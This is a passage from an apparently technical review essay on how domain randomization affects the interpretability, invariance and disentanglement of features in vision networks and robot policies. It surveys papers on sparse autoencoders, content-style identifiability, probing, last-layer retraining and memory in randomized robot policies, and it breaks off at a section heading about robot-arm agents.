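Nobody appears to have published a replication of the CoinRun experiment between 2021 and 2026. Nobody seems to have rated the interpretability of features at different levels of texture randomization either, although in 2019 Dai and colleagues compared the filters of robot-arm agents trained with and without randomization. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandey, 2025) examined game agents in procedurally generated environments, but compared learning algorithms rather than degrees of diversity. The remaining evidence is indirect.

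Some of the evidence on this view comes from image models. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) measured interpretability with a guessing game. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely did, then guessed which of two new images activated it more. The researchers collected over 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine networks. This method is sounder than having two researchers rate their own networks.

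When the example images were natural photographs, participants were right about 80% of the time for every network, compared with 50% for guessing. Units of networks trained on 400 million images were no easier to interpret than units of similar networks trained on about 1 million. This is evidence against the view that more varied images always make features more interpretable.

This result counts against the idea that more diversity always helps, but it provides little evidence about training on less varied data, where Hilton and colleagues saw the change. ImageNet's million photographs may already be diverse enough that adding more doesn't help, and in CoinRun too the ratings stopped rising after 30,000 levels. The networks with more data also trained on a different objective, matching images to captions, which could have hidden a benefit.

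Zimmermann and colleagues also tested a network trained on adversarial images, which are altered slightly to cause errors. Its feature visualizations were significantly more helpful than those of the ordinary version, though natural photographs were still much more helpful. In CoinRun, a brief trial of adversarial training made no noticeable difference, which is at least consistent with the suggestion that the game is too undemanding for the network.

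Some kinds of variation may make networks less interpretable. *Analyzing Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation on Model Interpretability* (2023) reports that training on composites of different photographs lowered interpretability, including the number of concepts that people could recognise in the network's units. Such composites make the training data more varied, though they differ greatly from rendered scenes with random textures.

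### Memorized features in robot policies

The closest thing to a later test of the hypothesis is *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026). It studies vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. The paper compares two versions of one model, π0.5. One had its final training on LIBERO, a set of simulated table-top tasks with only about 20 visual environments, and the other on DROID, a much larger collection of recordings of real robots in many places.

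A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each vector of activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a learned list. Researchers use it to separate features that share the same units. Swann and colleagues used one with 2,048 directions for each layer of the model's vision-language part, at most 100 of them active at a time. They called a direction "general" if it responded to the same kind of event, such as a grasp, across many episodes, and "memorized" if it stayed active through much of an episode and responded only to one or two scenes. They labelled 30 directions by hand for each dataset and trained a simple classifier to sort the rest.

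In the vision-language part, 2.6% of the features were general in the LIBERO version and 10.8% in the DROID version. This supports the first step of Hilton and colleagues' argument, that diversity makes features more general.

The second step has less support. Swann and colleagues randomly sampled 20 features from each of two layers and judged whether each feature consistently matched an event or visual state that a person could identify. In the LIBERO version, 34 of 40 features passed, compared with 31 of 40 in the DROID version. The difference is too small to mean much, but there is no sign that DROID's more diverse data helped. In one LIBERO layer, the classifier labeled only 32 of 2,044 features as general, but 18 of the 20 sampled features were interpretable, so nearly all of those 18 must have been memorized.

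This contradicts the "only if" half of the hypothesis, if "interpretable" means that a person can say what a feature responds to. The result disagrees with the CoinRun ratings partly because the definitions differ. Hilton and colleagues' raters penalized features for focusing on irrelevant scenery, whereas a feature tied to one kitchen counter could count as interpretable under this definition.

The general features did affect the robot's behaviour. One normally became active when the gripper was above an object and about to grasp it. When Swann and colleagues artificially increased its activation in simulation, the robot moved to the object and hovered there without picking it up. Increasing the activation of many other features with clear meanings had little or unpredictable effect.

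The comparison between the two versions is weak because their datasets differ in size, episode length and whether the scenes are real, as well as in diversity. The classifiers also differ. For a feature that appears in 60% of episodes, switches on once in each of them for a fifth of the episode, and has a peak activation of 0.3, the published formulas give a 24% chance of being general under the LIBERO classifier and 57% under the DROID one. A more lenient standard may be reasonable for DROID, where a feature has to recur across more varied scenes to appear in 60% of episodes, but it could account for part of the gap between 2.6% and 10.8%. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) also applies sparse autoencoders to robot policies, but to compare types of model. A cleaner test would train the same policy twice on the same simulated tasks, once with random textures and once without, and have raters judge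 the features of both without knowing which was which.

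## The view that randomization produces invariance without disentanglement

A more modest view than the diversity hypothesis is that randomizing appearance removes it from the representation but does not separate the factors that remain. The units of a network trained this way would not respond to the wallpaper, but they could still mix a ball's position with its size. The best support for this view is von Kügelgen and colleagues' theorem about networks trained on pairs of images. Robot policies don't usually train on such pairs, so the theorem applies to them only in part.

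### What training on pairs recovers

The theorem assumes that a few hidden factors determine each image. Some are content and the others are style, and a fixed process *f*, such as a renderer, turns them into a picture:

image = *f*(content, style)

A second view of the same scene keeps the content and changes some or all of the style:

second view = *f*(content, new style)

In the red-ball example, the ball's position *p* and size *s* are content, and the table's texture *t* is style. The second view changes only *t*, so randomization is again an intervention.

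The encoder *g* is a network that turns each image into a list of numbers between 0 and 1, with one number for each content factor. Training minimizes

average squared distance between *g*(image) and *g*(second view) − entropy of *g*(image)

The distance term rewards alignment, meaning that both views get the same representation. A network could satisfy this term alone by giving every image the same representation, which would be useless. The entropy term prevents this, because entropy is highest when the outputs spread evenly over the whole range. Contrastive learning, a common way to train image networks without labels, approximates this objective by pulling together the representations of two versions of one picture and pushing apart those of different pictures.

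The proof starts from an encoder that does as well as possible on both terms by extracting the content and transforming it so that the outputs are evenly spread. Any other optimal encoder must therefore also align the two views exactly and spread its outputs evenly. If its output depended on the table's texture, even over a small range of scenes, some pairs of views would get different outputs and the alignment would not be exact, so the output must depend on content alone. A smooth function that turns the content into evenly spread outputs must also be invertible, so no content is lost.

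The encoder then block-identifies the content, which means its output equals *h*(content) for some invertible function *h*. The output holds all the information about the content and nothing else, but it may mix the individual content factors together.

### Why the content can stay mixed

The definition allows *h* to be any invertible function, including one that mixes the factors. Suppose that *p* and *s* vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1, so that each scene is a point in a square. An encoder could ignore the texture and twist the square about its centre, turning points within 0.2 of the centre by 45 degrees, points further out by less and less, and points more than 0.5 away not at all. The twist only moves points around circles, so they still fill the square evenly. This encoder therefore does exactly as well on the objective as one that outputs *p* and *s* themselves.

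Near the centre, however, both of its outputs mix the two factors. If the ball moves from *p* = 0.5 to *p* = 0.6 while its size stays at 0.5, both outputs rise from 0.50 to 0.57. If the size grows by 0.1 instead, one output falls to 0.43 and the other rises to 0.57. The mixing also varies across the square, since the same unit that encodes only position near the corners encodes both factors near the centre.

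The theorem allows such mixing but doesn't show that training produces it. The accompanying experiments can't show this either, because they test how well the whole representation predicts each factor. *Variance Fingerprints* (Smith, 2026) points out that such a test cannot distinguish an encoder that outputs a shape's horizontal and vertical position from one that outputs their sum and difference.

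### What training on reward leaves out

The theorem has demanding assumptions:

- The image must reveal every factor, so a ball hidden behind a box breaks the theorem.
- All factors must be continuous, which excludes object categories.
- The content must be identical in both views.
- Every style factor must sometimes change, and factors that change together must be able to do so in any combination.
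- The encoder must have as many outputs as there are content factors.
- Training must find the best possible encoder, given unlimited data.

A simulator meets some of these conditions better than photo editing does, because it can redraw one texture and leave everything else unchanged.

A more basic problem is that training a policy on reward alone doesn't minimize this objective, because it includes no term that makes the representations of two renderings of the same scene agree. When Dai and colleagues changed the colours at every timestep, consecutive frames showed nearly the same scene in different colours, but an ordinary reward doesn't depend on whether the network represents those frames alike. It also doesn't favour keeping all the content, so a policy that only has to touch the ball can discard information about the ball's size. Such a policy may still become invariant, but the theorem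 doesn't guarantee it.

Other theorems cover training on labels, which is how a policy learns when it copies recorded choices among a few actions. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) analyse classifiers whose correct label probabilities depend on weighted sums of the hidden factors. If the layer is wide enough, the best representation has two parts. One is a linear mixture of the factors that matter for the label. The other lies in directions that the last step ignores, and training doesn't constrain it. The earlier pair of units *p* + *t* and *p* − *t* fits this description because the texture is in their difference, which the last step never uses.

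In *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) had proved the more optimistic result that training on class labels recovers all the hidden factors, up to a linear mixture, if the classes are numerous and varied enough. They also trained networks to classify simple rendered objects, then used a linear probe to predict other factors from the representation. On one set of rendered rooms, the correlation between true and predicted values was 0.99 for the object's size and 0.93 for its viewing angle, compared with 0.21 and 0.04 for a linear probe on the raw pixels.

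This result is useful to anyone who wants to reuse the representation, but it is evidence against the idea that invariance arises automatically. Size and viewing angle are nuisance factors for a network that only has to name the shape, and both varied freely in training, yet both remained easy to read from the representation. The comparison with raw pixels doesn't show how easily they could be read from an untrained network of the same width.

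### Why style can stay predictable

von Kügelgen and colleagues tested their theorem on artificial data with five content factors and five style factors. They trained an encoder with five outputs on pairs of views, then predicted the true factors from those outputs. The scores below are R², the share of a factor's variance that the prediction explains.

| Chance that each style factor changes | Factors correlated within each block? | Style depends on content? | Content R² | Style R² |
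|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | no | no | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 75% | no | no | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 75% | yes | no | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 75% | yes | yes | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The encoder recovered the content almost perfectly in every case. In the first two rows, where all the factors are independent, the outputs contained almost no information about style. The higher style scores in the last two rows have separate causes.

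When the content factors correlate with one another, fewer than five numbers can describe them. This leaves the encoder with spare capacity, which training uses to encode style because doing so raises the entropy. This is a real failure of invariance, and a smaller encoder would reduce it.

The score of 0.80 arises mainly because style in the last row depends partly on content, so knowing the content is enough to predict much of the style. Similarly, if most camels stand in deserts, a representation that encodes only the animal allows a good guess at the landscape. The representation can still be perfectly invariant, in the sense that repainting the landscape wouldn't change it. A probe that finds the texture is therefore evidence against invariance only if texture and content are independent in the test images. Researchers who probe randomized policies should use randomized scenes for the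 probe as well.

The strength of the randomization also matters, but less than the weight on alignment. Eastwood, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Supervised Disentanglement by Leveraging Structure in Data Augmentations*, trained encoders on small coloured shapes with weak, medium and strong alterations. With the standard objective, the R² for colour was 0.93, 0.73 and 0.31. When they raised the weight on alignment until the two views nearly coincided, the R² values fell to 0.21, 0.10 and 0.10. So an objective that rewards alignment can still leave colour partly readable after strong randomization.

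### Tests on rendered objects

For a more realistic test, von Kügelgen and colleagues built Causal3DIdent, a set of rendered images of seven classes of object, including a teapot, a hare and a dragon. Each object floats above a coloured ground under a coloured spotlight. The position, rotation and hue of the object depend partly on its class.

They made the second view either by data augmentation, cropping or recolouring the finished image, or by changing the hidden factors and rendering a new image, which is much closer to domain randomization. The encoder had eight outputs. The table gives accuracy for the object's class, where guessing would give about 0.14, and R² for the other factors.

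| How the views differ | Class | Object position | Object rotation | Object hue | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recoloured | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Small crops, recoloured | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Rendered with new hues | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
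| Rendered with new positions | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.97 |

Recolouring removed the hues, as intended, but the class was hard to recover even though recolouring doesn't change it. With crops, the encoder kept the background hue perfectly and lost most or all of the class, because two crops of one image share a background hue and the encoder can match them by that alone. Combining small crops with recolouring removed this shortcut, and the class score rose to 1.00. Contrastive learning ordinarily uses both alterations, which work much better together than either does alone.

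Rendering new views preserved the class every time, which is encouraging for simulators, but it didn't preserve all the content. When only the hues change, the object's rotation is content, and the theorem predicts that the encoder keeps it. In the final layer, however, the R² for rotation was only 0.30, barely higher than the 0.28 found when the researchers randomized the rotation itself, which made it style that the encoder should drop. Each class has its own typical rotation in this dataset, so the class alone may account for most of both scores.

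The layer just before the final stage held much more information. With randomized hues, the score for the object's height above the ground was 0.15 at the output and 0.88 in the earlier layer. Von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that the earlier layer is useful because it preserves content, not because it preserves style. Their hue results fit this, since the score for the object's hue rose only from 0.30 to 0.34. Their position results don't fit it, because when positions were randomized, the average score for object position was 0.16 at the output and 0.81 in the earlier layer. Some of the difference may be due to the earlier layer having 100 units instead of eight. Even so, a network trained explicitly for invariance seems to have become invariant mainly in its final stage.

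### When another task needs the discarded information

In this theory, content means whatever the randomization does not change. Whoever chooses the alterations therefore decides what counts as content, perhaps without noticing. Randomizing colours makes colour a style factor, and an encoder that successfully ignores it loses the colour information used to tell ripe fruit from unripe.

Eastwood and colleagues object to pure invariance because "one task's style may be another's content". Discarding colour and orientation can help a network name everyday objects, but it can hurt when the network has to tell similar species apart or outline objects. They cite Ericsson and colleagues, who found that a network's accuracy on ImageNet was a poor guide to how well its representation worked for object detection.

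*InfoNCE* (Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues, 2024) connects the same loss to weaknesses in CLIP and other widely used models that match images to captions. These models capture broad meaning but often miss low-level visual detail and assign attributes to the wrong objects. The loss is a plausible explanation, but these models differ from other vision systems in many ways besides their training objective.

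The objection is weaker for a robot with one fixed task, whose designers know that the table's texture will never matter, than for a general-purpose policy that may later be told to fetch the checked cloth.

### Keeping style in separate spaces

Eastwood and colleagues propose using randomization to separate the style factors instead of discarding them. This requires control over which alterations the two views share. In their example, the software randomizes an image's colour and rotation, and it produces three kinds of pairs:

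| What the two views share | What differs | Where training aligns them |
|---|---|---|
| content only | colour and rotation | content space |
| content and colour | rotation | colour space |
| content and rotation | colour | rotation space |

Each space is a separate set of outputs on top of a common network. The pairs that train the colour space share both colour and content, so alignment alone would let that space hold content as well. The method therefore also maximizes the joint entropy of all three spaces. A second copy of the content adds nothing to the joint entropy, so the objective favours a colour space that holds only colour. A further entropy term for the content space ensures that the content ends up there instead of spreading across the others.

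Eastwood and colleagues prove that this recovers each style factor separately, provided that the altered style factors are independent of the content and of one another. They consider recovery infeasible in what they call the most realistic case, where style depends on content and the alteration changes it only slightly. A simulator avoids this difficulty because it can sample each colour independently of the scene's contents. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) proves that one can recover content and style from images from several domains without assuming that the factors are independent. The proof instead requires, among other conditions, that the styles differ enough between domains.

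The method's guarantee doesn't cover the content space, which the theorem still recovers only as a block. A robot trained this way could have separate outputs for colour and lighting but mixed outputs for position and size.

Eastwood and colleagues then trained networks on ImageNet, with one style space for spatial alterations (crops and flips) and another for appearance (colour and blur). They tested the frozen representations on 13 other tasks. Contrastive networks usually have a small final part that users discard after training, so the table gives results from before and after this part. The spatial scores are R² multiplied by 100, and the ImageNet and appearance scores are accuracy percentages.

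| Representation | ImageNet | Spatial tasks | Appearance tasks | Average of 13 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final outputs, standard method | 56.5 | 23.8 | 67.8 | 47.9 |
| Final outputs, separate spaces | 49.0 | 39.1 | 62.8 | 50.6 |
| Earlier layer, standard method | 68.1 | 51.9 | 83.7 | 68.9 |
| Earlier layer, separate spaces | 61.7 | 47.1 | 77.6 | 62.6 |

At the final outputs, separate spaces greatly improved spatial tasks, such as locating a bird's body parts, which gives the objection to pure invariance some support. But they lowered accuracy on ImageNet and worsened results on the appearance tasks, even though appearance had its own space. Discarding the final part of the standard network and using the layer before it gave better results on every group of tasks than either version achieved at its outputs. Much of the information that invariance seemed to destroy was therefore still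 available in that earlier layer, where separate spaces made results worse.

These scores measure usefulness, so they don't show whether the spaces were disentangled on ImageNet.

### Recent results on sorting the content

Disentanglement from unlabelled images alone is impossible in general, so some extra signal is necessary. Recent theorems suggest that the amount of variation can supply it. Rusak and colleagues argue that real alterations don't divide factors neatly into content and style. A crop changes an object's position drastically, blurring changes its sharpness moderately, and neither is meant to change its class. They modified the contrastive objective so that the model learns during training how much each output may vary between views. Under their assumptions, only factors that vary by the same amount can remain mixed. On ImageNet and on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, their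 method recovered more of the lost information but gave lower classification accuracy.

Their proof assumes that the factors are spread evenly over a sphere, which rules out stretching one factor relative to another. Without such an assumption, different amounts of variation aren't enough to disentangle the factors, as Smith shows for factors with Gaussian noise. If horizontal position always jitters twice as much as vertical position, an encoder can rescale one until the jitters match and then mix the two as before.

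Smith's solution is to change the ratio from scene to scene and record the settings. Suppose each scene has a recorded strength *k*, and between views of that scene the horizontal position has variance *eᵏ* and the vertical position has variance *e²ᵏ*. When *k* is 0, both variances are 1, and the sum and difference of the positions are uncorrelated. When *k* is 1, the variances are 2.7 and 7.4, and the sum and difference have a correlation of −0.46. An encoder that outputs sums and differences therefore fails a training objective that requires independent outputs in every scene.

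Smith tested this on simple white shapes, using random shifts and zooms. The alignment score was the average correlation between each factor and its best-matching output.

| Variation in strength between scenes | Alignment score | R² from the whole representation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.837 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.932 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.579 | 0.39 |

Moderate variation separated the factors better and left about the same amount of information in the representation. The largest setting reduced both the separation and the information, possibly because it also made the shifts much larger. Even the encoder in the first row scored 0.837, so the factors were far from completely mixed without the special design, though Smith's objective also discourages correlated outputs. The method requires the designer to know the factors in advance and vary the content itself. A robot simulator could vary the content,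 but randomizing only textures and lights would not.

Units can also come to encode one factor each for reasons unrelated to randomization. Zhou and Klindt prove that this happens if activations can't be negative, training favours small activations, and there are as many units as factors. Their proof also assumes a particular kind of data in which factors are usually near zero. In their simulations, encoders with non-negative outputs learned one factor per unit on such data, but units mixed factors when outputs were unrestricted or factors were spread over a sphere. If a randomized policy had one factor per unit, the cause might therefore be its activation function. Comparing it with an unrandomized policy of the same design would help show whether randomization contributed.

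## The view that the network keeps the randomized information and works around it

Randomization might change what a network uses more than what it encodes. On this view, a robot policy trained on a thousand different table-tops may still encode the table-top well in its activations, even though its actions no longer depend on it. Perhaps the later layers do not use the texture. Or perhaps a network with memory identifies the current conditions and adjusts its behaviour to them, in which case it would need to keep the randomized information.

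### What stays readable in image classifiers

Yan and Huang (2020), in *Do CNNs Encode Data Augmentations?*, tested whether image classifiers encode the changes that data augmentation makes. They froze two standard networks trained on ImageNet, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. They made two versions of each photograph that differed in the amount of one alteration, such as zoom or hue, and trained a linear probe on the activations to pick the version with more of it. The table shows the probe's accuracy on new photographs when it was given activations from only one block of ResNet-18's layers. Guessing would give 50%.

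| What the probe reads | Zoom | Aspect ratio | Hue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 (earliest) | 92.2% | 78.7% | 77.5% |
| Block 2 | 92.8% | 86.3% | 76.6% |
| Block 3 | 89.1% | 88.8% | 73.0% |
| Block 4 | 90.0% | 87.2% | 72.5% |
| Block 5 | 85.1% | 79.1% | 67.5% |
| Block 6 (latest) | 82.9% | 62.8% | 65.8% |
| Raw pixels | 46.4% | 54.9% | 65.0% |

The signal is strongest in the early or middle blocks and fades after that, though a good deal about zoom can still be recovered from the last block. Yan and Huang suggest that the network gradually normalizes the alterations away. The hue figures are weaker evidence for this than they look, because part of the decline on new photographs is probably overfitting, which gets worse as the blocks get wider. On the photographs used to fit the probe, accuracy for hue rose from 75% in the first block to 82% in the last. Yan and Huang also note that a more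 powerful probe might recover more from the late layers. They had no comparison networks trained without augmentation, so their results can't show the effect of augmentation itself.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, did use untrained networks as a baseline. They made images that each combined one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, and trained networks to name one of the three features while the other two varied independently of the answer, as in randomized scenes. Even before training, a linear probe could identify all three features well above chance. Training made the named feature easier for the probe to identify and the other two harder, though still above chance.

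So training partly suppressed the irrelevant features but didn't erase them. Hermann and Lampinen also varied how often a second feature matched the main one, from 10% of images (chance) to 90%. The second feature was about equally readable at most of these levels, and was slightly more readable than in the untrained network only at 90%. Breaking a moderate correlation therefore made little difference to what the network encoded. However, the main feature predicted the label perfectly, so the network never needed the second one. A noisier main feature, like the shape cue in the earlier regression, would be a harder test.

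### Retraining only the last layer

If randomization mainly changes which information a network uses, a network trained without it should already encode the relevant object, and retraining its last layer should be enough to make it robust. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, using Waterbirds, a set of images of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. They varied how often the background matched the bird in training. The table gives accuracy for the combination of bird and background on which the network did worst, first on ordinary test images and then with the background replaced by plain grey.

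| Background matches bird in training | Worst accuracy, ordinary images | Worst accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (chance) | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the bottom row relied heavily on the background, but with the background removed, it recognised birds almost as well as the network in the top row. Kirichenko and colleagues then froze a network trained on the 95% data and fitted a new last layer on a small set of images with all combinations equally common. The network's accuracy on its worst combination rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while its average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

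These networks had first trained on ImageNet and may have learned to recognise birds there. Smaller networks without this pretraining gave similar results on images that paired an easy digit with a harder picture, except when the digit always predicted whether the picture showed a car or a truck. In that case, a probe could not recover the type of vehicle well.

Texture is also harder to fix at the last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues used Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet that removes the original textures by repainting each photograph in another style. They measured how often a network followed shape when shape and texture disagreed:

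| Training data | Whole network trained | Only the last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 21.4% | not applicable |
| Stylized ImageNet | 81.4% | 34.0% |
| Both | 34.7% | 30.6% |

With both kinds of image together, retraining only the last layer achieved nearly as much as training the whole network, but with stylized images alone it achieved about a fifth of the possible change. Strong texture randomization therefore seems to alter the earlier layers, which counts against the view that it changes only how the network uses the information it keeps.

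A later paper, *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025), clarifies why the method succeeds on backgrounds. Fresh data helped mainly because its combinations were better balanced. As the argument from intervention predicts, retraining on data with the same imbalance as before gave no improvement over ordinary training. The experiments didn't support the initial hypothesis that fresh data helped because the network had not yet squeezed it into tight clusters.

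A network can encode a nuisance factor without using it, but how strongly it encodes the factor can still affect how much the last layer uses it. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show that common linear classifiers tend to rely on directions in which the activations vary a lot. If the background causes large changes in the activations, the classifier can use it with small weights, and training favours small weights. Whitening rescales the activations so that every direction varies equally, and it made classifiers more robust without any information about the spurious feature. In their simple two-cue model, the weights after whitening approach those of the earlier regression with equally noisy cues, after adjusting for the spurious cue's scale.

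### How much a game agent knows about its level

A game agent can overfit by recognising which training level it is in. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much its representation *Z* reveals about the identity *L* of the level. They use mutual information:

I(*Z*;*L*) = sum over all *z* and *l* of P(*z*, *l*) × log [P(*z*, *l*) / (P(*z*) × P(*l*))]

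This is zero if the representation is statistically independent of the level. With 200 equally common levels, it reaches its maximum of log 200, about 5.3, when the representation always identifies the level.

Garcin and colleagues prove that this quantity limits the generalization gap, which is the agent's average return on its training levels minus its average return on all levels:

gap ≤ √(2*R*² × I(*Z*;*L*) / *N*)

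Here *N* is the number of training levels and *R* is the width of the range that contains all possible returns. If *R* is 10, *N* is 200 and I(*Z*;*L*) is 3, the gap is at most 1.7. An agent whose representation contains no information about the level has no gap. Because this is only an upper limit, an agent whose representation identifies the level exactly may still generalize well.

The agents that Garcin and colleagues studied have two parts. The actor chooses the actions, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow, which helps to train the actor. The two often share one representation. Garcin and colleagues gave each part its own network and trained the agents on Procgen, a set of 16 games with software-generated levels. With PPO, a standard training algorithm, the actor's network held 20% less information about the level than a shared network did, and the critic's held 35%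 more. The separate networks even outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters, so size alone doesn't explain their advantage.

The difference makes sense because the right action usually depends on the immediate surroundings, while future reward depends on the rest of the level. Both parts were trained on the same varied levels, so what they encoded depended on what each had to output as well as on that variety. The 20% drop is modest, though, and lowers the formula's limit on the gap by only about 11%.

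The actor cannot always reduce I(*Z*;*L*) to zero, either. In an example from Garcin and colleagues, a robot inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The most compact representation that still allows perfect decisions has two states, "accept" and "reject". Suppose that 10% of parts are defective in one level and 50% in another. A "reject" state is then evidence for the second level, and I(*Z*;*L*) is about 0.10, compared with a maximum of 0.69 for two levels. No actor can remove this information and still make the right decisions. In von Kügelgen and colleagues' data, style could be predicted from content for a similar reason, with an R² of up to 0.80.

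This floor comes from differences in what the levels require. If a simulator draws wall textures independently of everything else, an ideal actor need not encode anything about them.

Garcin and colleagues also trained the actor with data augmentation. This improved scores on both training and unseen levels for all three algorithms they tried, but hardly changed I(*Z*;*L*). The result fits the idea that altering images changes behaviour more than it changes the information in the representation. It isn't decisive, because a level's identity includes its layout as well as its look. An actor could have lost information about the background and gained a similar amount about the layout, leaving I(*Z*;*L*) nearly the same.

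### Networks that work out their conditions

For a network with memory, ignoring the randomized information can be a mistake. In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) model randomization by having the simulator draw one of *M* environments at the start of each episode. The environments differ in physical properties such as friction, and the policy's input doesn't include which one was drawn. The policy with the best average result will generally base its actions on what has happened so far in the episode.

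Suppose a robot must hold a block that is either heavy or fragile, and a single observation doesn't show which. A heavy block needs a firm grip and a fragile one needs a gentle grip, and the robot loses one point for each step with the wrong grip. A policy without memory can only grip firmly with some fixed probability. Whatever that probability is, the policy loses an average of at least half a point per step on one of the two blocks, or 500 points in 1,000 steps. A policy with memory can try both grips and then keep using the one that works.

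Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this. They define the gap as the difference in total reward between the best policy for the real environment and the policy learned from randomization. The gap can grow in proportion to the number of steps, *H*, when the policy has no memory, but with memory it grows at most like √*H*, apart from a logarithmic factor, so the average reward lost per step shrinks towards zero. If each pair of environments differs clearly in at least one situation, the gap grows only like a power of log *H*.

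Their proof constructs a simpler policy that explores sensibly and loses at most *C* in any of the *M* environments, so it doesn't require knowing what the learned policy does. The learned policy has the best average, so its losses over all the environments add up to at most *MC*. None of these losses can be negative, so its loss in the real environment is at most *MC*.

The theorem assumes that the real environment is one of the simulated ones, or close to enough of them, and that training finds the best possible policy. It also assumes that the policy can get from any situation to any other in reasonable time, which a robot usually can't do after dropping its block on the floor.

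In two projects, OpenAI found this kind of knowledge in the memory of a policy that controls a robot hand. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), the hand turned a block in a simulator that varied physical properties between episodes. After five seconds of handling, a probe on the memory correctly predicted in 80% of cases whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) followed this up with a small nonlinear probe. The probe's accuracy was close to chance at the start of an episode. As the hand manipulated the cube, accuracy rose above 80% for the cube's size but stayed between 50% and 60% for its mass. The researchers suggest that mass matters less to a policy that turns the cube slowly. A policy that tossed a block around stored more information about the block's mass.

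They also compared four block-turning policies with increasingly wide randomization. After 4.8 seconds, the probe's accuracy for the block's size rose with the width of randomization, from 68% to 75%, 79% and 83%. If randomization simply made the memory invariant to size, accuracy should have fallen. But the policies with wider randomization had also trained for longer, which may account for some of the rise.

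The researchers tested whether the policy used its memory by erasing that memory during simulated episodes, after the tenth and thirtieth flips of the cube. The next flip took noticeably longer, and the policy then sped up again as it gathered new information. This shows that the policy used its memory, but because the researchers erased all of it, the test can't show that the policy used what it had stored about size.

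### Why appearance gives less reason to adapt

Both the theory and the probes concern physics, which changes the best action, as when a heavier block needs more force. Wall colour doesn't change where the hand should go, so a policy gains nothing by working out which wall it faces. In Chen and colleagues' terms, environments that differ only in wall colour share the same best policy. OpenAI's hand provides no evidence about appearance either, because its policy received positions instead of images. OpenAI randomized appearance only for a separate vision network that estimated those positions.

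Some visual conditions affect how a network should read an image. If the camera moves to one side by an amount *c*, a ball at position *p* might appear at *p* + *c*, and the network has to subtract *c*. When the edge of the table is in view, one image may be enough to work out *c*. When it isn't, earlier images may help, for example if they showed the robot's gripper at a known position. Remembering them is useful only if the camera stays put during the episode. When the software picks a new appearance at every timestep, as Dai and colleagues did with colours and textures, remembering the previous appearance doesn't help the network read the next image.

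Visual randomization should therefore encourage adaptation mainly for factors such as camera position and perhaps lighting, and much less for wallpaper.

### Separating "encoded" from "used"

A successful probe shows that information is available in a layer, provided the probe is reading the intended factor. Probes can also pick up a correlated factor, as Klein (2026) shows for language models in *Decodability Is Not Validity*. Klein trained probes to detect whether a restaurant review praised the service, using reviews in which opinions of the service and the food mostly agreed. In one model, several probes were statistically as accurate as the best one, yet rewriting only the comments about food moved their scores 54% to 83% of the way from one verdict on the service to the other. The shift was much smaller when the two opinions were independent in the probes' training data. This is another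 reason to use randomized scenes when probing a robot policy for texture.

To test whether the network uses the information a probe detects, researchers have to change the activations and watch the output. They could render many scenes twice, once with a plain table and once with a checked one, and compute the average difference in a layer's activations. They would then add this difference to the activations for a plain table and run the rest of the network. If the probe now classifies the table as checked but the robot's action stays the same, the layer encodes the texture in that direction and the later layers don't use it. In the red-ball example, the edit adds 1 to *p* + *t* and subtracts 1 from *p* − *t*, so half their sum is still *p*. A similar edit to the ball's position should change the action. If it doesn't, the edit was probably too weak to show anything.

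Replacing the whole layer with its activations for the checked table would be pointless in a network without memory, because the output would be the same as if the network had seen the checked table. The edit has to be partial, and partial edits can miss things, as Hilton and colleagues' removal of the buzzsaw feature did. Klein also cites research showing that the more completely such edits remove information about one factor, the more they tend to disturb others.

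Memory allows a cleaner test because it is separate from the current image. Researchers could run the same task under two camera positions and swap the memories halfway through. If the robot then reaches too far to one side, by about the difference between the two camera positions, it was using its memory to correct for the camera. If it carries on as before, it was not relying on anything that differed between the two memories, even if a probe can read the camera's position from them. Dai and colleagues ran a simpler test on their robot-arm agents by freezing the memory.

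## What was found inside robot arm agents trained with and without randomization

The frozen-memory test was one of many that Dai and colleagues ran on robot-arm agents trained with and without randomized visuals. The study first circulated in 2019, and the final version appeared in *Neurocomputing* in 2022. It remains the most direct comparison of the two kinds of agent, and it gives some support to each of the three views.

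### Forty agents and a red ball

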